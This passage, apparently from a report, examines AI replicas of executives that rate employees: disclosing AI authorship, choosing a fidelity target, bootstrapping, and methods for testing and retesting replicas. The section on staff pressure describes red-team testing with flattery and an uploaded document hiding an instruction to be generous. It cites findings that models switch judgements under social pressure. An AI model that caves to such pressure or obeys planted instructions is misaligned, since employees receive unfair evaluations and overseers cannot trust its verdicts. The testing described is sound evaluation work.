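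Hiding a replica's authorship is therefore hardest to defend where a company might be most tempted to do it. An employee who knows that a replica wrote "this shows poor commercial judgement" can discount the remark, ask the executive whether she agrees, or point out what the software could not have known. If he thinks the executive wrote it, he may do none of these and start looking for another job. In many cases, laws such as the EU's AI Act require disclosure anyway.

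The harm from disclosing that AI is speaking also depends on how employees encounter the replica. SMBC Group's staff choose to ask a chatbot called "AI CEO" for its opinion, so they have already accepted that they will hear from software. An employee who opens an email from the president thinks the president wrote it until he reads a note at the bottom saying that AI did. Most disclosure experiments resemble the email more than the chatbot, so they may exaggerate the harm to a replica that people choose to consult.

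A company can also soften employees' reactions by giving the executive a real part in the evaluation and telling employees what it was. The Hungarian participants reacted better the more the supervisor had contributed. Employees would probably respond much better to "The chief operating officer read your proposal and asked her replica to write up her comments" than to "AI generated this feedback". The description must be true to what the executive did. An executive who skimmed forty drafts in ten minutes and approved them all could say she had reviewed each one, but her employees would be no better informed than if she had not mentioned the replica.

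## What a replica should be faithful to

A company can honestly tell employees that a replica speaks for the chief operating officer only if the replica's judgements are in some sense hers. But an executive may say one thing in a speech, do another in a promotion meeting and regret both a year later. The company has to decide whether the replica should match her stated views, her actual decisions or her later judgement of them before anyone can say whether it succeeds.

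Researchers have not settled on what a replica should be faithful to. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a man's replica could pass for him among his friends, and they cite studies that compared replicas with people on social surveys, personality tests and economic games. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) distinguishes standing in for a person from acting on their behalf. A stand-in succeeds if it matches what the person would say or do. A replica that rates staff does both, and the two aims can conflict because an executive's first reaction to a candidate may not serve her or her company well.

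### Five possible targets

Suppose the hypothetical project lead took eight months of parental leave during the two years his file covers and led three projects in the other sixteen months. He still needs a 4 to be promoted.

| Target | What the replica would go by | Result for the project lead |
|---|---|---|
| Style | How the officer phrases things | A brisk comment that could accompany any score |
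| Past decisions | Her 34 memos, in which she nearly always turned down people who had led fewer than four projects in two years | A 3 |
| Stated principles | Her talks, in which she praises people who "own the outcome" | A 4, because he stayed with all three projects until hospitals were using the equipment |
| Judgement after reflection | What she would decide with the full facts and time to think | Unknown: perhaps a 4, or a 3 for a reason she never wrote down |
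| Duties under company policy and law | A company rule that managers must allow for parental leave | No deduction for the missing project, so a 4 if the rest of his file supports it |

Style is the easiest thing to imitate and has the least to do with the decision. A replica could capture the officer's manner perfectly and still pick its scores at random. Her stated principles concern the decision, and employees who have heard them can hold her to them, but they are vague. "Own the outcome" could justify giving an employee a 4 for finishing three projects, but the replica also used it to criticize him for bringing problems to her too quickly.

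Judgement after reflection is probably closest to what people mean by someone's real opinion. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on personality clones, argues that the best clone would change as the original would have changed, rather than stay identical to the original. The paper reports no experiments, and confirming such a change would probably require asking the officer. Even her answer might be unreliable. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* warns that people who help to design a preference agent may trust it too much, so she might approve a score from her replica that she would have questioned from a deputy.

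The officer can abandon her habits and revise her principles, but she can't waive her duties. She promotes people on the company's behalf, so she has to follow the leave rule even if she thinks it is foolish. A replica may have trouble putting such a rule ahead of her preferences. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) found that personalised models often apply a user's preferences where the context rules them out. The models could distinguish suitable cases from unsuitable ones, but having to write an answer at the same time made them more likely to apply the preference. Subtracting a fixed correction from their decision scores reduced the errors. If executives' preferences have the same effect, a replica could have the leave rule in its prompt and still mark the project lead down for leading only three projects.

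### What past decisions would pass on

A manager's ratings reveal a lot about the manager, so an officer's past decisions are a less objective target than they may seem, even though they show what she did rather than what she says about herself. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) found that two supervisors' overall ratings of the same employees had an average correlation of only 0.52. Individual supervisors were more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that each has a fairly stable personal standard. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found a higher correlation, 0.65. Agreement was lower for managerial jobs, the kind the project lead wants, than for other jobs (0.57 versus 0.68).

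*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) estimated where the differences between ratings come from. It used two sets of more than 2,000 managers, each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The raters' personal tendencies explained 62% of the variation in one set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance explained only 21% and 25%.

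More recent work found a similar pattern, although the figures depend on how many ratings a company combines. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues studied supervisors' ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer. For scores on a single skill, rater-related differences explained about 70% of the variation, and the managers' general performance explained 29%. When the researchers averaged across skills and about two supervisors per manager, rater-related differences and general performance each explained about half.

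Some of this disagreement may be useful information. Jackson and colleagues point out that one supervisor may see an employee with clients while another sees him organising deliveries, and he may be better at one than the other. They cite provisional estimates of about 0.80 for agreement between two raters who watch the same person at the same time in the same setting. Using a figure from research on assessment centres, where candidates perform several exercises, they suggest that a little over a third of the consistent differences between raters could reflect what each rater saw.

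This defence of human ratings does not help a replica much. The officer may have a distinctive view of someone because she watched him calm an angry surgeon, but her replica was not there and has only his file. It could copy her general severity or her dislike of long emails without having the first-hand knowledge that made her view useful.

Agreement among managers would not prove that the officer's memos were fair either. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, attribute 20% to 30% of the variation in ratings to the person rated, but warn that even this can include bias. If a company's supervisors share a prejudice against some group, they will agree more, and their prejudice will look like a difference in performance.

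A perfect copy of the officer would also apply her quirks to more people than she could. In most companies, an employee whom one manager underrates can hope to do better under another. If a replica rated everyone, every employee would face the same quirks in the same review season. The officer's habit of ignoring parental leave affects the few candidates she considers each year. Her replica could apply it to thousands of people, and might expose the company to discrimination claims even if she had never noticed the habit.

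### How a simple model can beat the judge

A model can copy someone's judgement without copying all of their mistakes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a method of translating an expert's rules into a quantitative model. The model imitates the expert but is often more accurate than the expert.

To build one, a researcher describes many cases with the same few numbers, such as test scores, and asks a judge to rate each case. A statistical method called linear regression finds the weight for each number that best reproduces the ratings. The resulting formula rates a new case by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The researcher doesn't need to know how any of the cases turned out.

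Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each psychologist's ratings, then compared the formula and the psychologist with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated for 86% of the psychologists. The margin was small. The typical correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formula and 0.28 for the psychologist. Formulas built on a tenth of the patients still beat the psychologists on the remaining patients in 72% of comparisons.

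Goldberg explained the result with an equation for the judge's accuracy:

> Judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)
>
> Formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best possible linear formula predicts the outcome, and G measures how closely the judge's formula resembles that one. Rₛ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own formula. C represents any valid insight that the formula misses. People get tired, bored or distracted, so Rₛ is below 1. For the typical psychologist, this inconsistency lowered accuracy by about 0.07, and the extra insight restored less than 0.05.

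The method removes inconsistency but not shared mistakes. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of them will weight it badly too. A formula based on the officer's memos would penalise parental leave more consistently than she does.

He also found that averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of 0.35, and modelling did not improve that figure. A company that wants better promotion decisions might therefore gain more by asking several managers than by copying one.

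#### When bootstrapping works

Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did.

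According to Dawes, linear formulas work well when people can express the evidence as numbers and each number points in a known direction, so that a higher test score is always a good sign. But the judge's particular weights may contribute very little. Dawes and a colleague compared judges with formulas that imitated them, formulas with random weights in the right direction, and formulas that weighted everything equally. The table shows average correlations with the correct answer:

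| Task | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting academics' ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
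| Estimating the value of ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights performed best every time, so the improvement came mostly from adding up sensible evidence consistently, which a company could do without studying the officer.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, even when information about outcomes is missing or vague. Armstrong cites three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions. But the benefit for an executive who judges staff may be close to zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined studies of 52 tasks and found that formulas did better than judges on 42 of them, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only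 0.03 over experts. It was also 0.03 on tasks where the correct answer was itself somebody's opinion, though there were only four of these. Neither 0.03 gain was reliably different from zero.

The hospital equipment company would also be short of data. Dawes recommends having 15 or 20 cases for each input to a formula before relying on fitted weights instead of equal ones. The officer's 34 memos would be enough to fit weights for two inputs at most.

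#### Why a language model is different

An executive replica does not automatically have the advantages of bootstrapping. A bootstrapping formula uses a few chosen numbers and always gives the same file the same score. A replica reads everything in the file, including the employee's writing style, and can score the same file differently from one run to the next. Nobody can look up how much weight the replica gives to a late delivery.

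A formula also averages out the officer's good and bad days, so it applies her usual standard. A replica tends to move her judgements towards the base model's standard instead. Peng and colleagues found that their replicas' answers differed from the real person's by 25% of the scale on average, but from the unmodified base model's by 17.5%. The replicas' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. On average, the replicas were no more accurate than versions given only 14 facts about the person, such as age, education and politics. The officer's replica might therefore judge partly as a typical woman of her age and education would.

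The base model removes some human failings. Peng and colleagues' replicas answered factual questions almost perfectly and tended to give more socially acceptable answers than the people they represented. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that replicas behaved more like the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks than like human decision makers. But they were more likely to keep errors that depend on how typical a description sounds, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that includes it. When deciding promotions, a replica could therefore overestimate the chance that a candidate will succeed because they fit the usual description of a leader.

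If a company does nothing to correct its replica, the replica will therefore still differ from the executive in ways that neither the executive nor the company chose. It will avoid some of the executive's errors and make some new ones.

### Copying or correcting

The main argument for copying the executive as closely as possible is that employees have been told whose opinion they are getting. If engineers made Uber's "Dara AI" more patient than Dara Khosrowshahi, the teams that rehearse with it would be less prepared for the real meeting.

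An inaccurate but kinder replica could do more harm in a promotion. Suppose engineers correct the officer's replica to allow for parental leave, and it gives the project lead a 4 in her name, which helps him win the promotion. He believes she supports him, but she still thinks he has led too few projects and keeps him off the largest contracts. The personnel department sees fair scores under her name, so it has no reason to speak to her about her attitude to leave.

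Correcting a replica also gives influence to whoever writes the corrections, and the corrections may not work. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found that instructing a model to adopt a kinder personality redistributed its biases rather than reducing them. An engineer who told the replica to be "fair-minded" might fix its treatment of parents but make it harsher on someone else without noticing.

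The case for correcting an officer's mistakes in the replica starts with the employee's interest in a fair decision. The project lead gains nothing from a replica that copies the officer's mistake exactly. Personnel departments already ask managers to reconsider ratings that look unfair, and few people would say this betrays the manager's character. If a company discovers that its replica penalises parental leave, the fact that the officer does too is a poor reason not to correct it.

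Experts interviewed for *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate their own users, thought a perfectly identical clone was neither feasible nor advisable. One warned that it would copy all of a client's insecurities, fears and judgements. But the study also notes that users can lose trust in a clone whose biases don't match their experience, for example if it is too cheerful with someone who is depressed. Therapy aims to change the person being copied. Most executives don't want that from a replica, but their employees might also stop trusting one that was implausibly nice.

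How closely a replica should copy an executive depends on what it is for. Close copying makes sense for rehearsals, where a team needs to predict the executive and can ignore the replica's comments afterwards, although the company should still remove anything unlawful. When a score affects someone's career, fairness matters more than resemblance. A company that uses AI for such scores should correct them for unfairness and present the result as its own assessment, without the executive's name, face or voice. It can ask the executive directly if it also wants her opinion.

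One way to correct a replica and honestly keep the officer's name on it is for the company to show her that she has been turning down people who took leave, and ask whether she wants to continue. If she is surprised and agrees to change, the corrected replica reflects her considered judgement better than her memos do. She would have to apply the new standard in person too, or employees would again be misled about what she thinks.

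If she refuses, the company should overrule her openly and apply its leave rule to her decisions as well as her replica's. If the company quietly changed the replica instead, she could keep breaking the rule while the replica told her staff that she followed it.

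## How fidelity can be tested

No company is known to have published a test of whether an executive's replica judges staff as the executive would. Researchers have tested simulations of other people, though, and a company could adapt their methods. Their results also show how a simulation can do well on a badly designed test while reproducing little that is particular to the person.

### Why sounding like the executive proves little

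The easiest test is to ask people whether the replica sounds like the executive, much as the Wade test did. *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) compares such recognition with judgement. Kassis's software collects a named expert's public work and turns it into a file that an AI agent can load. Four language models then guessed which of four experts each answer imitated, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their accuracy was 63% to 92% on short questions. It fell to between 50% and 63% when the same questions came with about 7,000 characters of evidence, and was hardly better than chance on detailed engineering tasks. A personnel file is detailed too, so a replica may be least recognisable when it evaluates an employee.

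Recognition did not depend on accurate information either. A profile the model wrote from memory was at least as recognisable as one based on the expert's work. But when Kassis asked about obscure opinions the experts had published, agents given a persona but no sources gave the wrong opinion on one to four of 20 questions. The same agent without a persona never gave a wrong opinion, because it declined to answer when it had no information. Giving a model someone's persona can apparently make it more likely to invent that person's views.

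Kassis could not establish whether the files made the agent judge as the experts would. With or without a file, the agent found 94% to 97% of the problems planted in engineering tasks, which left almost no room for improvement. A company would make the same mistake if it tested its replica on candidates whom any manager would promote.

### Choosing the cases and judging them blind

To test whether its replica judges promotions as the chief operating officer does, the hypothetical hospital equipment company needs cases that the replica has never had access to. Engineers must keep these cases, and any message that mentions their outcomes, out of the training data, the prompt and the searchable archive. Cases that arose after the replica's records end are safest.

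Some test cases should be a random sample of the company's normal work, to show how often the replica would be right in practice. Others should be difficult. Kassis recommends decisions where the expert's documented view differs from the model's usual answer, because if the replica agrees with the expert on these, the expert's influence is the likely reason. The company should report results for the two groups separately, since the hard cases would make the replica look worse than it is in ordinary use.

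The officer and the replica should judge from the same anonymised files, because if she recognised a candidate, she might use something she remembered about him that the replica could not know. Using these files makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out part of how she decides, such as asking a colleague what happened on a project.

The officer should write down her verdict and reasons before she sees the replica's, because people easily accept judgements they did not make. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty people chose the better of two AI-written answers and then explained their choice, but the page sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and many explained why the rejected answer was better. The officer would care more about promotions than the participants cared about the texts, but a replica's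 well-written explanation could still influence her.

The executive's general impression of her replica is also weak evidence of its fidelity. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people overestimated how closely an AI's choices matched their own preferences. There was little sign that experience corrected this.

Fidelity also includes judgements that the principal would endorse, even if she would not have thought of them. To test this, the company can show her unlabelled evaluations from the replica, a deputy and the base model after she has given her own verdicts. It should include a few that argue for the opposite of the replica's conclusion. If she endorses those as readily as the others, her approval is weak evidence of the replica's fidelity.

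Several weeks later, the executive should judge some of the candidates' files again, in a different order and with the names changed. This measures her self-consistency, or how often she gives the same verdict on the same case. If she changes her mind about one candidate in ten, the company can't expect a replica to match every verdict she gave the first time.

The company should also have the same files judged by a human deputy who knows the officer well and by the base model without her records. The deputy's results show what the company could achieve through ordinary delegation, and the base model's results show how much of the replica's agreement with her doesn't depend on her records.

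Testing a replica that decides promotions takes a lot of the executive's time. At 15 minutes a file, she would need 50 hours to judge 200 cases and another 12.5 hours to judge a quarter of them again. She can't test the replica properly without spending that time.

### Calculating agreement

Suppose the officer and the replica each judge 200 promotion cases, and each says yes to 40:

| | Replica says yes | Replica says no | Total |
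|---|---|---|---|
| Officer says yes | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Officer says no | 15 | 145 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the replica and the officer give the same verdict. Here it is (25 + 145) ÷ 200, or 85%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that turned everybody down would agree with the officer in 80% of cases.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

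> Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The officer and the replica each say yes to 20% of candidates. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and no in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree 68% of the time. They actually agree 85% of the time, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. Perfect agreement would give 1, and a program that always says no would get 0.

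Employees most want to know whether the replica would promote the same people as the officer, and neither figure measures this. Of the 40 people the officer would promote, the replica promotes 25 (62.5%) and turns down 15. It also promotes 15 people she would reject. Because the test includes only 40 people she would promote, the true share that the replica would also promote could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 76%.

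Kappa also depends on the share of candidates accepted. If both had accepted half of the candidates, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. A company should therefore compare the kappas of its replica, deputy and base model only on the same cases.

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's self-consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a result of 1 means the simulation matches the person as well as she matches herself. Suppose the officer judges all 200 cases again, says yes to 40, and gives the same verdict as before in 90% of the 200. The replica's score is then 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or 94%, but the program that always answers no scores 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 89%.

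The division can therefore make a poor simulation look good. Dividing kappas instead avoids this particular problem. The officer's kappa with herself is about 0.69. The replica's kappa is 77% of that, and the program that always says no still gets zero.

A replica can also score above 1. Suppose the officer has a settled view of every candidate but departs from it at random in one case in twenty. Two rounds of her verdicts would agree about 90% of the time, while a replica that always gave her settled view would match either round 95% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* proposes instead that a clone should match the whole range of responses a person might give. That standard would suit borderline candidates whom the officer accepts one month and rejects the next, but she would have to judge each file many times to show her range.

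The comparison with the base model may matter more than any of these calculations. If the base model agreed with the officer in 84% of cases without her records, the records would have added one percentage point, and the company would have little reason to put her name on the replica.

### Comparing reasons and changing one fact

The replica can reach the same decision as the officer for a reason she would reject. For example, both might turn down a candidate, the officer because he hid a safety problem and the replica because his reports were short. Their agreement would be a coincidence, and the replica may approve the next person who hides a problem in a long report.

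To compare reasons, the company can list the facts that the officer and the replica each relied on and whether each fact counted for or against the candidate. Whoever compares the lists should not know which is the officer's, and should see the reasons in neutral wording, because tone can influence a reader. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Another model then read the reviews without their scores and decided which papers to accept. Its acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower when it relied on a newer model's criticisms than when it relied on an older model's. The gap fell to 24 points after Guo had the criticisms rewritten to remove judgemental language but keep every technical point.

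Stated reasons may not have produced the verdict, so the company should also use paired cases, two files that differ in a single fact. For example, one version of the project lead's file could mention eight months of parental leave, while the other shows the same work without the leave. The officer should judge the two versions weeks apart, with other details disguised. If the replica's verdict changes where hers does not, the replica is using a fact that she ignores or giving it more weight than she does.

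Comparing a single pair of files proves little, because a replica's scores can vary between runs. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) dealt with this in a simulation of doctors making decisions together. It reused the same specialist statements throughout and changed only the personas of the doctors leading the discussion. It ran each version several times and counted the cases in which the runs did not all reach the same ruling. The company could likewise run each version of the project lead's file ten times. If the replica gives him a 4 nine times when the file omits his leave and twice when it includes it, the leave is lowering his score, even if the explanation never mentions it.

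### How many cases would reveal a rare error

Average agreement can hide rare but serious errors, such as falsely accusing someone of misconduct. Suppose testers find no such errors in 300 independent cases. If the true error rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding none, so the test can't confidently rule out a rate of about 1%. At that rate, a replica that commented on 20,000 drafts a year would make about 200 serious errors.

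If a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible. To bring that rate down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 cases without an error. SMBC Group's safety check, with more than 300 queries, was therefore large enough to catch common problems but could easily have missed rare ones.

The cases also have to be independent. Thirty versions of each of ten files provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases, because a replica that handles one version of a file safely will probably handle the others safely too.

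### How accurately models simulate individuals

No published study tests how well a model predicts a particular executive's judgements of staff. The largest body of evidence concerns survey answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults after an AI had interviewed each of them for about two hours. The latest version of the study, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, compares several ways of predicting their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

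| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The original 2024 version reported that simulations based on interviews predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own. The best simulation in the new version reaches about 92% by that measure, but predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 75%. The best simulation therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is more informative than the 92% figure.

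Park and colleagues also had people play five economic games with real money at stake, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The simulations predicted their choices no better than simple methods did. The simulations' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without capturing how they act on them. An executive's speeches could have the same limitation.

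Peng and colleagues got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the 2025 project whose replicas stayed close to their base model. Across 164 measures in 19 new studies, the correlation between people's answers and their replicas' averaged only about 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. For replicas with no personal data, it was 0.08. The correlation was lower on questions that involved positive or negative evaluations, which is discouraging for a system meant to evaluate people.

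Replicas can have high average accuracy despite such weak correlations because most people give similar answers to many questions. Replicas built from *Twin-2K-500*, the survey that supplied Peng and colleagues' personal data, had earlier reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of people's consistency with their own answers, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). But Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that predicting everyone would give the average answer to each question did slightly better than the replicas on that dataset and three others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models with personality questionnaires, likewise concludes that a low average error does not show that a model has captured an individual.

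Ahn and colleagues then measured how people differed from the average answer and how much of that difference was stable. In *Twin-2K-500*, where people had answered the same questions twice, 61.2% of the variation was stable and the rest was noise. The replicas explained about 5%. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions rather than a general tendency to answer high or low. An executive, for example, might be strict about missed deadlines but relaxed about budgets, rather than strict in general. The replicas recovered about a tenth of these specific differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

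Park and colleagues' simulations did capture individuals, agreeing with the real person more often (73% of the time) than with a simulation that had no personal information (64%). Peng and colleagues found the reverse. A newer model may partly explain the difference, although several other models that Peng and colleagues tried did no better than their original one. The questions probably mattered too. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview, but much of what remained was about attitudes and circumstances that people had discussed at length, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar matters in new studies. Ahn and colleagues saw a similar pattern within a single dataset, where replicas captured far more of people's specific opinions about policies than of their answers to other questions.

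Research on chief financial officers fits this explanation. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had a model predict 6,075 answers that these officers had given about their optimism over the American economy. Its predictions explained 10% of the variation for officers with no earlier answers on record, 33% for those with one to three, and 49% for those with more than three. When Graham and colleagues varied the prompt for the same group of officers, predictions based on a company description and a web search together explained about 10%, while predictions based on the officer's past answers alone explained 31%.

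These results come closest to a test of real executives, and they suggest that a replica needs examples of the decisions it will imitate more than speeches. But the officers answered the same question every time, whereas each promotion case is different, so an executive's verdict on one project lead is a less direct guide to their verdict on the next.

Judges, like executives, decide new cases about other people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict how eleven US Supreme Court justices had answered the main question in 110 cases. The models received the facts and a profile of the justice's legal outlook, compiled from earlier opinions, but not the justice's name. Their average accuracy was 61.7%, and the best model's was 71.2%. Without a profile, the test's design guaranteed a score of 50%.

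The models did much worse when a justice disagreed with the court. They correctly predicted 83% of the answers in majority opinions but only 41% of those in dissents. The profiles raised the figure for dissents from just 9%, but the models still leaned towards the majority's view. A replica with this tendency would be least reliable where an executive differs from other managers, which is where a company has most reason to want her opinion. However, Zheng and colleagues summarised each justice in only 14 numbers, and a fuller record might improve the predictions.

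Models also tend to make simulated people too similar, as Peng and colleagues' replicas did. The simulated finance chiefs' opinions had about 75% of the real spread in a typical quarter, and 90% for those with past answers. A replica might therefore correctly rate one candidate above another but still give nearly everyone a 3.

Fine-tuning can restore the variety without improving fidelity. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on people's earlier answers. Fine-tuning raised the spread of the model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model then recovered less than half as much of people's specific opinions as it had before. Park and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a model on other people's answers to the exact questions it would face, which raised accuracy to 75.2%. The hospital equipment company could not easily do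 the same, because it would need many executives' verdicts on the same promotion files.

### Changes after the replica is in use

A replica that passes its test may behave differently a few months later, so the company should keep a set of anchor cases, which are case files with the officer's dated verdicts. It should never add these files to the replica's records or show them to staff. It can then retest the replica on them whenever something changes.

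#### Model updates

Guo shows how much a new model version can change decisions. On a sample of 24 submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 82% of the papers it reviewed, and Opus 5.5, released about seven months later, recommended accepting 12%. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. Telling both models that the conference accepted about 30% of papers did not close the gap. But on a further 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73. A company that compared only how two versions of a replica ranked employees could therefore miss a sharp fall in promotions.

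Updates can also change how closely a model agrees with people. In Sunkavalli's tests, agreement with human essay graders clearly changed in four of five comparisons between versions, improving in some and worsening in others, although Sunkavalli had expected new versions to change mainly in strictness. The company therefore can't assume that a newer model will make a better replica.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even a fixed version can change, because the supplier controls the software that runs it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, in a model whose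 version the researchers had fixed, one bias halved between June and August while a related one did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the difference.

#### Long conversations

Testers usually ask a replica a question in a new conversation, but an employee may talk to it for an hour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that the original instructions influence the model less as the conversation gets longer.

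In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how far models drift from their usual manner over long sessions. They copied real programming sessions at several points and put test questions to the copies, so that the questions could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of equal length. In one long session, 17 of 23 models moved noticeably away from their usual assistant manner, often early on. A brief reminder restored it in nearly all the models they tried. They studied the models' default manner rather than imitations of real people, but a company could use the same method to test a replica.

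*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found only slight drift when people discussed coding or writing, and much more when they discussed emotional problems or philosophy. A replica might therefore behave consistently when it reviews slides but less so when an employee is upset about a rating, so the company should test both kinds of conversation.

Fine-tuned replicas may be steadier. In the simulated public meetings of *Point of Order* (2025), fine-tuning reduced the average change in how recognisable each speaker was from 0.128 to 0.080. However, this only measures whether the voice stays the same. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that a fine-tuned replica could keep the person's voice but lose their opinions.

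#### Pressure from staff

Employees who want a better evaluation have a reason to argue with the replica. Wu had language models choose the better of two answers, then put explicit social pressure on them to switch. Across 13 models, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Many of the same models had corrected a false statement made calmly about which answer they had chosen, so they had not simply lost track of their choice. Newer models may resist pressure better, but a company should not assume that they do.

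Testers can play employees who flatter the replica, repeat their objections or say that the executive has already agreed with them. They can also upload a document containing a hidden instruction to be generous. The company should count how often the replica changes its verdict without new evidence. It should also check that the replica changes its verdict when an employee supplies a relevant fact, because otherwise a replica that ignored everybody would pass.

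#### Changes in the executive's views

An executive's views can change after her replica is built. Kassis warns that a profile built from someone's record can preserve an opinion they have since abandoned. To detect such changes, the executive should judge some anchor cases again, along with some new ones. If she matched her own verdicts 90% of the time over a few weeks but only 75% of the time a year later, her standards have probably changed. The company should then replace the old verdicts and update the replica's records.

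#### A schedule for retesting

No study has established how often a company should retest a replica, so the intervals below are only a suggestion for one that gives consequential feedback:

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Before launch | All the cases, including paired cases, repeat judgements and the search for serious errors |
| Before changing the base model, instructions or records | The old and new versions on the same anchor cases, with strictness and agreement reported separately |
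| Every month | A small set of anchor cases, several times each, even if the company has changed nothing |
| Every three months | Long conversations and attempts at manipulation |
| Every six months | 50 files that the officer judges blind, half of them new |
| After a major change in strategy or in the officer's role | New cases on whatever has changed |

The company should decide before each test what result would make it suspend the replica. If it decides after seeing the figures, a manager who likes the replica will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

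### What tests cannot settle

A test can cover only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include. Suppose the hospital equipment company has to choose its first manager of a team made up mostly of AI agents. The officer has never made such a choice and may not know what she would look for. The replica will still produce an answer, but her past decisions can't show whether she would have reached the same one. The company could ask her afterwards, which would settle this case but not show how the replica will handle the next unfamiliar one. The company can instruct the replica to refer unfamiliar cases to her, and testers can use invented examples to check that it does, but it may not recognise every unfamiliar case.

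Fidelity is also harder to test if the officer starts to adopt the replica's answers as her own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-written version. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. That may be true, since people don't always express themselves well, but some may have adopted an opinion because the AI put it persuasively.

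After reading her replica's evaluations for a year, the officer might begin to think that good project leads settle problems themselves, even though that idea came from the base model. Her blind verdicts would then match the replica's more often, and the test would show an improvement even if the replica had not changed.

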